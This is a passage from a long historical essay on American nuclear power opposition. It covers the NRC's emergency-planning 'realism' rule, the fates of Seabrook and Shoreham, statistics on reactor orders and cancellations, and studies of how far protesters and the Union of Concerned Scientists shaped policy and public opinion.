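The NRC answered the refusals in a 1986 decision on Shoreham, which the First Circuit quoted in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988). The commissioners said that in a real accident state and county officials would be obliged to help, and would use LILCO's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". This reasoning became known as the realism doctrine, and the NRC wrote it into its general rule in 1987.

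Under the new rule, the NRC would assume that officials would do their best in an emergency, and it could presume that they would generally follow the company's plan. Opponents could rebut the second presumption, but the rule gave only one example of how, in which the state or county offered an adequate plan of its own in good faith. Doing so would have given the NRC what it needed to license the plant. The First Circuit noted that the wording allowed other kinds of rebuttal, but the court did not say what they might be.

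Massachusetts challenged the emergency planning rule in court, as did New York and Suffolk County jointly. More than a decade after the Clamshell's first occupation, UCS brought a third petition with the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, three towns and Congressman Edward Markey. Ellyn Weiss, who had written to the NRC with Ford in 1978 about the Rasmussen study, represented them. She had also appeared for Massachusetts in a Seabrook case in 1978, according to Coffin in *New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution*. Another scientists' group, Scientists and Engineers for Secure Energy, joined the utilities in defending the rule.

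The petitioners mainly argued that the NRC could not reasonably presume that governments would follow a plan they had refused to help write. The judges disagreed because they thought a government's refusal to plan for a plant it opposed did not show how it would act in an accident. They added that nobody disputed that officials prefer a planned response to an improvised one.

UCS also argued that the rule assumed states and towns would have the resources to carry out the company's plan. This was the better objection, because willing officials can still lack buses, staff or practice. The court replied that the rule contained no such assumption, and that it could not consider in this case the NRC's later criteria for judging plans. The petitioners also feared that the NRC would weigh a company's costs against public safety, which they thought a 1987 ruling in another UCS case forbade. The judges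 found nothing in the rule's wording to support this fear.

The court rejected all three petitions in September 1988. Opponents could still challenge the rule's use at a particular plant, but the presumption had removed much of the power that Suffolk County and Massachusetts had gained from the 1980 version.

### Bankruptcy, a settlement and a licence

Public Service was already bankrupt by the time of that ruling. State regulators had been considering emergency rates for the company, which argued that the 1979 ban on construction charges was unconstitutional. The state Supreme Court rejected that argument on 26 January in *Petition of Public Service Company of New Hampshire* (Batchelder 1988). Kreis quotes the opinion: "Essentially, the company seeks a bailout." Two days later the company filed for bankruptcy, the first electric utility to do so since the Great Depression.

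The company gave three reasons, which appear in the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Appeal of Richards* (1991): the size of its investment in Seabrook, the delay in getting an NRC licence, and the ban. It did not list the protests. The company had an interest in blaming the government, but its reasons are consistent with one another. Seabrook cost nearly $7 billion, against an original estimate of less than $1 billion for two reactors. New Hampshire's voters had helped to bring about the ban, and Massachusetts's refusal accounted for part of the delay. The ban and the delay did far more damage because the plant was so expensive.

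Shoreham's owner, LILCO, gave up next, although a court had just upheld the realism rule. LILCO had earlier proposed asking Congress for a law on the evacuation, without success. On 28 February 1989 Cuomo and LILCO announced a plan to close the plant, and on 19 May the company agreed not to run it. Under the settlement, Long Island's customers would pay most of the plant's $6 billion cost through a 3 per cent surcharge on their bills for 30 years. In 1992 a state authority bought the plant for one dollar.

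The county's refusal had delayed the plant for years, but by 1989 it was no longer certain to block a licence. The state could stop the plant for good because it could offer LILCO a way to recover its money. New Hampshire had barred Public Service from recovering any of its money until Seabrook ran, whereas Cuomo's government could make repayment conditional on Shoreham staying shut.

Massachusetts had nothing similar to offer because Seabrook was in New Hampshire, where state officials were helping the plant to open and regulators set its main owner's rates. After the NRC changed its rule, the company wrote its own evacuation plans for the six Massachusetts towns. The Los Angeles Times' *Seabrook Evacuation Plans Tentatively Approved* reported that the plans had won tentative approval by December 1988. In June 1989 police arrested 687 protesters who had climbed the fence with makeshift ladders,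 but the licensing went ahead.

That October an NRC appeal board described the emergency-planning rule as a "second tier" safety standard. The New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution (1989) protested that this made the rule's terms discretionary. On 9 November the agency authorised a full-power licence, and opponents asked the commissioners to revoke the authorisation (Massachusetts Attorney General, *Intervenors' Supplemental Motion and Memorandum in Support of November 13 Motion*, 1989). The NRC issued the licence in March 1990, and Seabrook began commercial operation that August.

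Massachusetts, the League and the Coalition appealed. UCS was not among the petitioners Buckley listed in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, et al*. In January 1991, when the reactor had already been selling power for months, the judges upheld its licence but sent back one question, whether the NRC could refuse to hear a late complaint about a June 1988 exercise. According to an NRC litigation report, the ruling UCS had won in 1984 was one possible basis for sending the question back.

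New Hampshire's customers also paid. In November 1989 the state agreed to let Northeast Utilities take over Public Service for $2.3 billion, slightly less than 35 per cent of Seabrook's cost. In return, base rates would rise by an average of 5.5 per cent a year for seven years, or about 45 per cent altogether. Some shareholders thought the increases too low and a ratepayers' group thought them too high, and both appealed. Robert Backus, the League's lawyer, represented the ratepayers. Thomas Rath, who as attorney general had offered the Clamshell its lawful rally in 1978, represented Northeast Utilities. The state Supreme Court dismissed both appeals in 1991, after regulators told it that the usual way of setting rates would probably have made them even higher.

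## How much the critics and protesters changed US nuclear policy

When Seabrook began selling power in 1990, no American utility had ordered a reactor for twelve years. Veterans of the movement claim some credit for this, and some supporters of nuclear power blame them for it, but orders had nearly stopped before the first occupation.

### Orders and cancellations

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives the number of reactors that utilities and government agencies ordered each year and the number of orders that utilities later cancelled.

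| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 103 | 0 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |
| Total | 259 | 124 |

Reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975, before the Clamshell Alliance formed in July 1976. By the end of 1976 utilities had placed all but six of the 259 orders and cancelled 30 reactors, about a quarter of all eventual cancellations. They cancelled another 10 in 1977. The table gives only yearly totals, so between 30 and 40 cancellations came before the occupation of 30 April 1977.

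The occupation therefore cannot have caused the collapse in orders. It might have helped prevent a recovery and contributed to some of the 84 cancellations after 1977. UCS is unlikely to explain the collapse either, because orders peaked in 1972 and 1973, when Ford and Kendall were questioning the AEC's experts and the press was starting to report the answers.

Most plants that were already under way still opened. The United States had 67 licensed reactors at the end of 1977 and 112 at the end of 1990, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from 12 to 19 per cent.

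### Three accounts of the decline

Harvey Wasserman, who helped run the Clamshell's media work from 1976 to 1978, gives the occupation the most credit. In Common Dreams (2007) he called the release of the last prisoners on 13 May 1977 a definitive victory over corporate power. He argued that the prisoners' two weeks in the armories made the world's journalists look seriously at nuclear power for the first time, and that dozens of alliances then formed at other sites. Without the protests, he thought, the accident at Three Mile Island might have earned "a few paragraphs in the local papers". He concluded that the demonstrations were "key to keeping nearly 880 US reactors unbuilt".

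Wasserman got the 880 by subtracting the reactors that existed from the 1,000 that President Nixon had promised by the year 2000. But utilities ordered only 259, so most of the 880 were never ordered. He also pointed out that no reactor ordered since 13 May 1977 had been finished, which was true when he wrote. But the same article says that no reactor ordered since 1974 had been finished, so the cutoff came about three years before the occupation. His remark about Three Mile Island is hard to believe, because the accident set off a mass exodus. The protests may well have given reporters a ready supply of critics to call.

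Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, made a smaller claim in the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated*, published forty years after the occupation. He said that the Clamshell had "nationalized consciousness about nuclear power" and inspired similar groups, and that their influence on policy-makers "certainly mattered". The newspaper also attributed to him the view that the movement was a significant reason the 1,000 reactors never appeared, which is a stronger claim than the words it quoted. The alliances that copied the Clamshell are good evidence that it inspired others. Its influence on policy-makers is harder to establish, because the NRC gave other reasons in its orders on Seabrook and Diablo Canyon.

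The third account is economic. In *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, listed five main reasons utilities were canceling or postponing power plants of all kinds. The first was that growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply since 1974. The others were trouble raising money, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power, and construction problems such as shortages of skilled workers.

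High interest rates made this worse for reactors, because a utility might borrow for ten years before it had any power to sell. At 12 per cent interest, a debt doubles in about six years. A lawsuit that delayed construction by six months therefore cost a utility much more in 1980 than it would have in 1965.

In *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, the sociologist Stephen Adair (2001) argued that, contrary to the usual account, the industry's decline produced the protest. Changes in financial and energy markets in the early 1970s threatened nuclear power, and its supporters in business and politics responded with a political defence of the industry. That defence let people see who held power over them and gave them a visible target and a shared sense of injustice. Adair's main case is Seabrook, where he thought the defence was most visible.

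The order figures fit this sequence well. But Adair's argument works better for the Clamshell than for opposition to reactors in general, because Californians had already forced Pacific Gas and Electric to give up a plant at Bodega Bay in 1964, when the industry was growing. Even if Adair is right, protest could have further damaged an industry that was already in trouble.

### The reasons utilities gave

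The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) is the fullest study of why utilities cancelled reactors. It covers the 100 reactors that, by its count, utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982, 28 of them before 1977 (two fewer than in the agency's later table). For the most expensive cancellations that state regulators had already ruled on, the agency took the reasons from the rulings. For the rest, it asked the utilities.

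Lower forecasts of demand were a reason for about half of the cancellations. Until 1972 the industry's regional councils expected peak demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year or more, which would have required doubling the country's generating capacity in ten years. By the early 1980s they expected between 1.8 and 4.2 per cent. Shortage of money was the only reason for 5 cancellations and a contributing reason for 39. Changing regulations, licensing delays and uncertainty about future standards contributed to 37, but utilities never gave them as the sole reason. In 18 cases another source of power had become cheaper, and in 6 a state had refused the plant a certificate. Most cancellations had more than one reason, and the researchers did not try to weigh their relative importance.

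Utilities had a motive to choose their reasons carefully, because regulators let them recover lost money from customers only where the regulators thought the spending was prudent. Protest would have been a convenient excuse, as would falling demand and federal red tape, but it was not among the five main reasons. It could have contributed to some of them, particularly the state refusals, for which the researchers listed political opposition as one cause.

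Slow demand cannot fully explain the reactor cancellations, because it affected every kind of power plant. Over the same period, utilities cancelled almost 110,000 megawatts of planned reactors, compared with about 23,000 megawatts from 39 planned coal, oil and gas plants. The Energy Information Administration thought reactors were more exposed because they took longer to build, cost more and had an unpredictable final price. Opponents could add to the delay and uncertainty, because intervenors lengthened some cases and helped make the rules less predictable.

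Site occupations are a poor explanation for most of the early cancellations. The Clamshell occupied a site where construction was under way, but utilities had not started building any of the reactors they cancelled before 1980. Many of those reactors had no construction permit, and some had no site.

By the end of the 1980s, public opposition had become one of the reasons utilities ordered no new nuclear plants. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had studied demand, costs, regulation and public acceptance, and called nuclear power an option that no utility "would seriously consider". A later GAO report, with figures up to December 1988, gave increased costs and strong public opposition as the reasons against a new plant. The public and politicians were also reacting to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so it is impossible to say how much of the opposition the alliances caused.

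### What the statistical studies found

In theory, a statistical comparison of reactors that faced more opposition with reactors that faced less could separate the effect of protest from everything else. Alessandro Piazza, a nuclear engineer who became an organisation theorist, tried several versions of this comparison. A chapter of *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (Piazza 2016), written with Fabrizio Perretti, covers 214 reactors that utilities finished or cancelled between 1970 and 2000. Piazza read some 9,000 *New York Times* articles, kept the roughly 5,700 that were about civilian nuclear power in the US, and marked each as positive, negative or neutral. He measured stigma, meaning public disapproval of the whole industry, by the share of negative articles over the previous three years.

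When that share rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, a cancellation became about 13 per cent more likely on average. The effect ranged from 5 to 20 per cent and was smaller when the newspaper published a lot about nuclear power. Piazza and Perretti suspected that readers and managers got used to the criticism. Utilities that relied more heavily on nuclear plants were less likely to cancel.

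A weakness of this study is that its measure of stigma has only one value a year for the whole country. Interest rates and demand forecasts also changed nationally from year to year, and the study controlled for coal and oil prices but not for these. The effect it attributes to bad press may therefore be due to bad economic conditions. To check whether cost explained the result, the study estimated costs for 84 reactors and found no significant difference between those that utilities finished and those they cancelled, but only 10 of the 84 were cancelled, too few to settle the matter. Because it focused on companies' decisions, the study also left out reactors that state governments or courts had stopped, such as two at Jamesport, New York. Those would be some of the most interesting cases for a study of what opponents achieved.

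Another chapter, written with the sociologist Dan Wang, examines protests against planned plants. Cancellations were more likely after protests that made fewer claims and used a wider range of tactics, and less likely when other protests were making many different claims. This suggests that opponents did better when they combined marches, lawsuits and occupations in pursuit of roughly the same goal, though it does not show that occupations were necessary.

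Reactor cancellations can also lead to more protests. Piazza and Perretti (2019), in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, matched 341 antinuclear protests, reported in the *New York Times* between 1960 and 1995, with the 237 reactors that utilities had proposed since 1953. They compared US counties within 100 miles of a proposed reactor over time. After a utility cancelled a nearby reactor, the number of antinuclear protests in a county rose by about 27 per cent. After a utility finished one, the number fell by about 14 per cent, while protests on other subjects rose by about 2 per cent. Piazza and Perretti think that victories encouraged activists and defeats sent them to other causes. When protests and cancellations occur close together, the cancellations may therefore have come first.

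They also mapped the protests, which clustered in the Northeast, in California and the Pacific Northwest, and near big cities. The South and the Midwest had many proposed reactors but little protest. Yet when the Energy Information Administration listed the reactors most likely to be cancelled next, in 1982, it expected the Southeast to account for between a third and more than half of the cancellations. The main reason was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company with no shortage of capital, which had planned for demand that did not arrive. This is some of the best evidence that reactor projects could fail without much protest.

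Protest could have hurt the companies financially by making it harder for them to raise rates. *The impact of social activism on corporate nonmarket performance* compares utilities that had nuclear plants between 1970 and 1995, and reports that those facing protests did worse when they asked regulators for higher rates. The paper's explanation is that politicians, and the regulators who depend on them, are sensitive to public displays of anger. New Hampshire's ban on construction charges would be an example if the occupations helped elect Governor Gallen. But protesters may have picked the companies whose plants were furthest over budget, and regulators had reason to be strict with those companies anyway.

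The sociologist Marco Giugni tested the effect on government policy more directly, using yearly figures on American ecology, antinuclear and peace protest from the 1970s to the mid-1990s. He found little sign that protest changed policy by itself, though it seemed to matter more when protesters had allies in government and public opinion on their side. Most of his figures are from after reactor orders had collapsed, so they cannot explain the collapse.

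### Rules, accidents and the cost of a reactor

None of the studies above separates the effects of the expert critics from those of the occupiers, but the individual cases do. The cooling rule, the deadline for safety equipment and the review of construction during appeals came out of hearings, petitions and lawsuits. No occupation produced a comparable change. At most, the blockade at Diablo Canyon may have made the NRC more careful to be seen consulting its critics.

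The bigger changes, on fire protection and evacuation, followed accidents. Opponents contributed by being ready to use the new rules, as Suffolk County did at Shoreham.

UCS wanted a halt to reactor licensing but got only requirements that reactors could meet while still operating. The Clamshell wanted no more reactors built, and for three decades the country started hardly any, though mostly for reasons other than the Clamshell's protests.

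In the early 1980s, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff fitted a formula to the costs of 46 reactors to estimate how much tighter rules had added to the price. According to Piazza, the formula accounted for more than 90 per cent of the differences in cost, using factors such as a reactor's size and location, its builder's experience, and how much nuclear capacity the country already had. Komanoff used existing capacity as a measure of regulation because, as more reactors ran, more faults came to light and regulators required more of the next plant.

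On this view, much of the extra cost came from operating experience, and critics mainly made the faults harder to ignore. But total nuclear capacity rose every year, and so did other things that made construction expensive, so the formula cannot isolate the effect of rules. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT instead broke reactor costs down by component over five decades. They found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation was only part of the reason.

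Rules and soft costs are hard to separate, because a rule that changes halfway through construction makes supervisors and engineers redo their work. At Diablo Canyon, though, PG&E's own mistakes caused much of the rework, so it would be unfair to blame the critics for that cost.

### Did the country burn more coal instead?

The most serious charge against the movement is that it made the air dirtier. Paul Lorenzini (2016), in *Nuclear power*, traces the argument to 1974, when the Sierra Club's board voted nine to four to oppose nuclear power. The two scientists on the board voted against the policy because they expected more environmental damage from coal, and Lorenzini writes that they were right. He co-founded NuScale Power, a reactor company, so he has an interest in the matter, but the basic point does not depend on him. In ordinary operation, coal plants emit carbon dioxide and smoke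 that kills people, while reactors emit neither.

The other half of the charge is that the stricter rules added little safety. At least one good example is the AEC's 1971 cut in permitted radioactive releases, which it proposed partly to quieten critics. The LOFT tests' finding that the cooling calculations were cautious also supports this. According to the Boston Globe, nobody is known to have died from a radiation leak at an American nuclear plant since an explosion at a test reactor in Idaho in 1961.

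That record could mean that the rules worked or that they were never needed. Counting reactor-years is some help. The Energy Information Administration's yearly totals add up to roughly 550 reactor-years before the accident at Three Mile Island, including small government plants, and about 2,400 from 1980 to 2003. The only meltdown of a large commercial reactor in that record was the Three Mile Island accident, at the end of the first period. If the risk had never changed, there would still have been nearly a one in five chance of a single meltdown falling that early. The figures therefore suggest, but do not prove, that reactors became safer, and they do not show whether the cause was the NRC's rules, better training or the operators' fear of another accident.

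The charge about coal depends on what would have replaced the reactors. If utilities had built all 100 of the units they cancelled by 1982 and run them at 58 per cent of capacity, about the average for the 1980s, the units would have produced around 560 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is nearly as much as all American reactors together generated in 1990. If all of that output had displaced coal, it would have greatly reduced emissions.

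That figure is not a good estimate of the movement's effect, because utilities gave up many of these plants when they no longer expected to need the power, and they cancelled fossil-fuel plants too. The Energy Information Administration thought that many of the cancelled and threatened reactors would have saved customers money if finished, but mainly by replacing oil and gas. In another study, from 1982, the agency found that reactors entering service in 1995 would be clearly cheaper than coal plants only in New England and the South Atlantic states, so utilities elsewhere could choose coal on price even if they faced no protests.

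This reply doesn't fully answer the charge. Opponents caused some of the regulation and delay that had raised the price of reactors, so in some places they must have tipped the choice towards coal. It would take a plant-by-plant study to find out how many. The critics had also spent much more effort on the dangers of reactors than on the alternatives. UCS could reply that it had never asked for coal, only for reactors that met a better standard, but a utility that needed a new plant in 1975 had few other large options.

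The question is clearer when a working reactor closes. The last two reactors at Indian Point, which UCS had tried to close in 1979, shut down in 2020 and 2021. Governor Andrew Cuomo, whose father had closed Shoreham as governor, supported the closure. According to Jacobin's *How Liberals Created, Then Destroyed, Publicly Owned Nuclear Power* (2022), an opinion piece that regrets the closure, the two reactors had supplied a quarter of New York City's electricity. Gas plants supplied most of the replacement, and carbon emissions from the state's power plants rose by 15 per cent. Robin Thompson, who spent 11 days in a New Hampshire armory in 1977, told the Boston Globe that rising emissions gave her pause, but she still considered nuclear power "an absolute disaster waiting to happen".

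### How long the changes lasted

The gap in new projects lasted about thirty years. Saul's *The Renewed Interest in New Nuclear Construction in the United States* describes how companies began to apply for licences again in 2007. Two of the reactors that followed, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. No one had occupied the site, and the reactors had a kind of licence that Congress and the NRC had designed to avoid the old two-stage process. This counts against the idea that protesters and hearings were the main reasons reactors were expensive.

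Congress has since moved away from the caution it once demanded. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, lowered fees for companies applying to license advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The Senate passed the act 88 to 2. One of the two opponents was Edward Markey, who as a congressman had joined UCS in challenging the realism rule.

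In May 2025 President Trump went further with a set of executive orders. One required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. It also called for simplifying public hearings and cutting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. Congress had written both the hearings and the committee into law after the dispute over the Detroit reactor.

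The executive order blamed the NRC for the long pause, noting how few of the reactors the agency had approved since 1978 had ever entered service. But utilities ordered no reactors between 1979 and 2003, and the NRC could not approve reactors that nobody was asking to build.

The NRC has until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations under the order. Congress separated the regulator from the promoter in 1974, and that separation is still law, as is the right to a hearing under section 189(a). A president can't repeal either by executive order. Most of what UCS won, though, was detailed requirements, which are easier to undo because the agency that made them can repeal them by the same procedure.

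## Whether the scientists gained or lost standing

Any effect of the occupiers on the scientists' standing should be easiest to see in the 23 months between the mass arrests at Seabrook, which began on 1 May 1977, and the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. Before the arrests, the Clamshell had held only two small occupations. After the accident, people had a reason to listen to UCS that had nothing to do with Seabrook.

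### Hearings and regulators

UCS's access to hearings hardly changed. Licensing boards admitted it at Pilgrim in 1971 and at Three Mile Island in 1980, under rules that let in almost any group.

The regulators' responses to UCS's claims did change. The AEC tightened its cooling rule modestly in 1973, after two and a half years of argument, and refused to stop licensing plants. In November 1977 the NRC's commissioners met within a week of receiving UCS's petition on cables and connectors, and in January 1979 they withdrew their endorsement of the summary of WASH-1400. If the occupations helped UCS with anyone, it was probably with the NRC in these months.

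But the NRC had other reasons to be more receptive, none of which depended on the protests at Seabrook. President Carter's first appointees to the commission took office in August 1977, three months before the petition. The petition relied on a government laboratory's tests and came after the Browns Ferry fire, and Congressman Udall was pressing the agency about WASH-1400.

UCS had also got regulators to act before the site occupations began. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, wrote that after UCS raised the alarm over emergency cooling, the government changed reactor operating procedures and started a crash research programme. Cohen, who thought UCS had formed over this issue, was not sympathetic to the group and called the experiments behind the alarm "very crude".

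A survey from after the accident gives a less flattering picture. In October 1980 Robert Cohen and Robert Lichter mailed a questionnaire to 472 people who made or influenced nuclear policy, and published the results in *The Decision Makers Speak* (1983). They analysed 274 replies, including 127 from the industry and 12 from the leaders of activist groups. Among the outside experts, 69 per cent wanted to develop nuclear power rapidly. About four in five of the members of Congress and of the regulators outside the NRC favoured developing it at some speed, though only 27 per cent of those approached in Congress had replied. Asked who should have great influence over nuclear development, 36 per cent of the activists named public interest groups, compared with 1 per cent of the industry executives and hardly anyone in the other categories.

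UCS could not have taken much comfort from that, but five months earlier the NRC had set the deadline for safety equipment in response to UCS's petition. Officials could evidently act on a critic's evidence while believing that critics in general should have little say. Cohen and Lichter's survey put the Clamshell Alliance in one category with the Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council, and with only 12 replies they could not have compared occupiers with litigants. They also did not ask the other respondents whether they saw a difference.

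Some evidence suggests that officials made distinctions of this kind. *Perception and evaluation of public opinion by decision makers*, a doctoral thesis on nuclear policy, reports that decision makers considered the antinuclear movement an important influence on public opinion but did not accept that it spoke for the public. They thought the public had a legitimate part in nuclear decisions if it had been exposed to the relevant information and expertise. Such officials would have given little weight to an occupation in itself, but they might have given some to a technical report if they trusted whoever wrote it.

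### Whom reporters called

UCS also had press attention before the mass arrests. By May 1977 it had already received coverage through the ABC documentary of 1973 and Robert Pollard's resignation on *60 Minutes*.

Lichter and the political scientist Stanley Rothman made the best-known count of experts in nuclear news, analysing major coverage of nuclear safety from 1970 to 1983. They summarised it after the Chernobyl disaster in *Whose `expert' views on nuclear power?* in The Christian Science Monitor. Antinuclear stories outnumbered pro-nuclear ones by two to one, both on network television and in the leading newsmagazines. Among the experts cited, critics outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in the newsmagazines and by five to one on television. The coverage was already negative before Three Mile Island and became more so afterwards.

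Lichter and Rothman did not say how many of the critics came from UCS, but they named Daniel Ford, whom they called its spokesman, as one of the "longtime nuclear critics" who were back on the evening news after Chernobyl. So UCS was still a regular source nine years after the mass arrests. But Lichter and Rothman's totals combine fourteen years of coverage, so they would not show a change in the spring of 1977.

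Lichter and Rothman attributed the imbalance to antinuclear scientists being more willing to go public and writing fewer articles for academic journals but many more popular ones. Later, in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987), they also argued that journalists' own ideologies affected their coverage, and that the coverage was partly why the public misjudged what scientists believed. These explanations are plausible, but there is also a more mundane one. Nuclear safety makes the news when something goes wrong, and a reporter covering a fire or a leak already has the company's and the regulator's accounts, so the person left to call is a critic. If Lichter and Rothman did not count company and government spokesmen as experts, the ratio would overstate how one-sided the stories were.

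None of these explanations depends on the Clamshell Alliance. The occupations probably led reporters to seek out engineers and physicists critical of nuclear power for more stories, but no count of UCS's press appearances before and after May 1977 is available to confirm this.

### What the public thought

Opinion polls are more plentiful, though most were about reactors and not the people arguing over them. In 1975 a Harris poll reported by Time found 63 per cent of Americans in favour of building more nuclear plants. According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, supporters outnumbered opponents in Harris's polls by three to one in the mid-1970s and by two to one in October 1978. That decline overlaps with the occupations. But Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), who screened about 230 surveys for a government laboratory, judged in *Nuclear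 Power and the Public* that national support was "quite steady" through the mid- and late 1970s, until the Three Mile Island accident. Any effect the Clamshell had on national opinion was small enough for them to miss.

Opinion about local plants moved further. In October 1978, four months after the big rally at Seabrook, Harris found for the first time a strong majority against a nuclear plant in the respondent's own community, 56 per cent to 35. Resources calls this a sharp reversal. Rankin and colleagues describe a steady decline in support since the early 1970s, and a slow decline can look like a reversal when support falls below half. The decline began several years before the Clamshell existed, so the Clamshell cannot have started it.

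Three Mile Island had a larger effect on national opinion, but much of it faded. In Harris's polls, the gap between those for and against more plants shrank from 26 points to 1 just after the accident, recovered to 19 by August 1979, and was 12 in January 1980.

The antinuclear movement itself gained little. In a 1978 poll, 44 per cent of respondents were neutral towards it and 21 per cent were unsympathetic. When pollsters asked again three months after the accident, neutrality had dropped by 9 points, sympathy had risen by 4 and lack of sympathy had risen by half a point. Resources interprets this as polarisation, which seems too strong for a rise of half a point. The 1978 poll was taken after the mass arrests, so it cannot show how they affected opinion.

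The public's views after the accident were much closer to those of UCS than to those of the occupiers. Between 67 and 75 per cent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the safety questions were answered, while only 15 to 20 per cent wanted to close every plant permanently and build no more. The Clamshell's demand may have made a pause look moderate by contrast, but people may equally have preferred a pause because it cost less. Opposition could also vary by 40 percentage points, depending on how strong an assurance of safety the question included. Voters were less willing than poll respondents to restrict nuclear power. They rejected restrictions in California and six other states in 1976, and in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota in 1980, though Oregon's voters approved a halt in 1980 until there was a federal site for nuclear waste.

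There is less evidence on whom the public trusted. The poll closest in date to the mass arrests was taken by Cambridge Reports early in 1977 and is described in Resources' *Public Perceptions of the Energy Problem*. About one person in four would have put a lot of trust in Ralph Nader for information on saving energy, about the same as for the Energy Research and Development Administration, which promoted reactors, and about four times as many as for business or labour leaders. One in three would have put a lot of trust in scientists and engineers, the same as for the president. The poll asked about conservation, so it is only a rough guide to whom people trusted on reactors. Still, a group with "scientists" in its name and Nader's endorsement had some public trust to draw on before the Clamshell became famous.

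### What other scientists thought

Opponents of nuclear power were a small minority among scientists. Lichter and Rothman's survey of 279 energy scientists found that 95 per cent supported nuclear power and 70 per cent wanted to develop it rapidly. They also polled 1,000 leading scientists and engineers, chosen at random from *Who's Who* listings, who endorsed the safety of American plants by about six to one. Two-thirds said they would live near a reactor.

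Lichter and Rothman asked about nuclear power as a whole, not about UCS, so these figures do not show that scientists rejected UCS, as is sometimes assumed. A physicist could favour building reactors quickly and also believe that the AEC had hidden its doubts about emergency cooling, as several at Oak Ridge did. Harold Lewis's panel endorsed the method behind WASH-1400 but agreed with UCS about the report's summary.

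The surveys show that UCS did not speak for its profession on whether to stop licensing. That was probably true from the beginning, since Ford and Kendall had struggled to raise money from colleagues before any site occupation. Lichter and Rothman's surveys have no counterparts from before 1977, so they cannot show whether scientists came to think less of UCS after the arrests.

### Did anyone blame the scientists for the occupiers?

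If UCS lost standing through its association with protesters, the writing of the industry's supporters would show it. Some of them did group UCS with protesters. *The Downside of Nuclear Power*, a 2006 essay by Shaffer, a nuclear engineer who had spent decades working in power plants, puts UCS in a single list of "Opponents" with Greenpeace, the New England Coalition and the Traprock Peace Center. Shaffer accepted that opponents were right about conservation and care for the environment. But he argued that scientists and engineers did not dispute the facts about nuclear power, and that the few who opposed it did so because of personal values about how safe is safe enough.

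Shaffer's argument would damage UCS's standing if readers accepted it, because it treats expert judgment as mere opinion. It is also wrong about at least two disputes. The AEC's own specialists disagreed about emergency cooling on technical grounds, and the mistakes the Lewis panel found in WASH-1400 had nothing to do with values. But Shaffer objected to UCS's conclusions, and would have done so without the Clamshell or its occupations.

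Grandy and Hiatt describe a case of guilt by association in the campaign against abortion. Radicals burned down clinics, and politicians used the arson to discredit moderate groups such as the National Right to Life Coalition. The nearest equivalent at Seabrook was Governor Thomson's talk of a violent plot, but he accused the Clamshell, not the scientists in Massachusetts.

UCS could also have protected itself by denouncing the occupations, but neither Ford nor Kendall is known to have commented on them publicly. They may have approved but thought it unwise to say so, disapproved but wanted to avoid a quarrel, or been busy with WASH-1400. UCS's later choice of allies is slightly better evidence. In the 1980s it went to court alongside two of the groups that had fought Seabrook's licence. It would probably have filed separately if it had been anxious to keep its distance from the protest.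 Lochbaum did distance UCS somewhat from the movement by saying it was neither for nor against nuclear power, but that was three decades later.

### Four readings of the record

The case for a gain depends mostly on timing. The NRC responded to UCS faster after May 1977, the month the Clamshell put nuclear power on the front pages. But UCS's support among scientists and its place in the press had been growing since 1972, and the petition and the WASH-1400 dispute both had ordinary explanations. Diablo Canyon is a better example of a gain because the NRC let the plant's opponents comment on who checked the design, though UCS is not known to have been among them.

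If UCS had lost standing, its petitions would have gone unanswered, its press appearances would have dropped or its allies would have broken with it. None of these happened, and the NRC withdrew the summary of WASH-1400 in the period when any loss should have been greatest. Losses are harder to detect than gains, though, because a foundation that decided not to give money, or a national laboratory engineer who decided not to return Kendall's calls, would have left no record.

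The best reading is therefore that the occupations had no effect on UCS's standing in Washington, or at least none large enough to matter. The two groups worked in different places and asked different people for different things. Officials judged UCS largely by documents it had obtained from the government's own laboratories, and arrests in New Hampshire did not change the quality of those documents. Membership and income are the only measures that could still show an effect. Herbert Haines's original evidence for radical flank effects was financial. According to Social Change Lab, he found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations as more radical black organisations appeared. Testing for the same effect on UCS would require its yearly accounts.

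The occupiers did gain credibility from the experts. The Clamshell used technical claims in its pamphlets, and defendants from Montague to Diablo Canyon called experts as witnesses. Polls suggest why the occupiers needed this help. Rankin and colleagues found that safety was the main reason people gave for opposing nuclear power, and that reactor accidents were the most common worry. In one national survey, concern about reactor safety had three to four times as much effect as concern about waste on whether a person would accept a plant within five miles. The Clamshell's own complaint was about who got to decide, but the public was persuaded by the safety argument UCS had been making since 1971.

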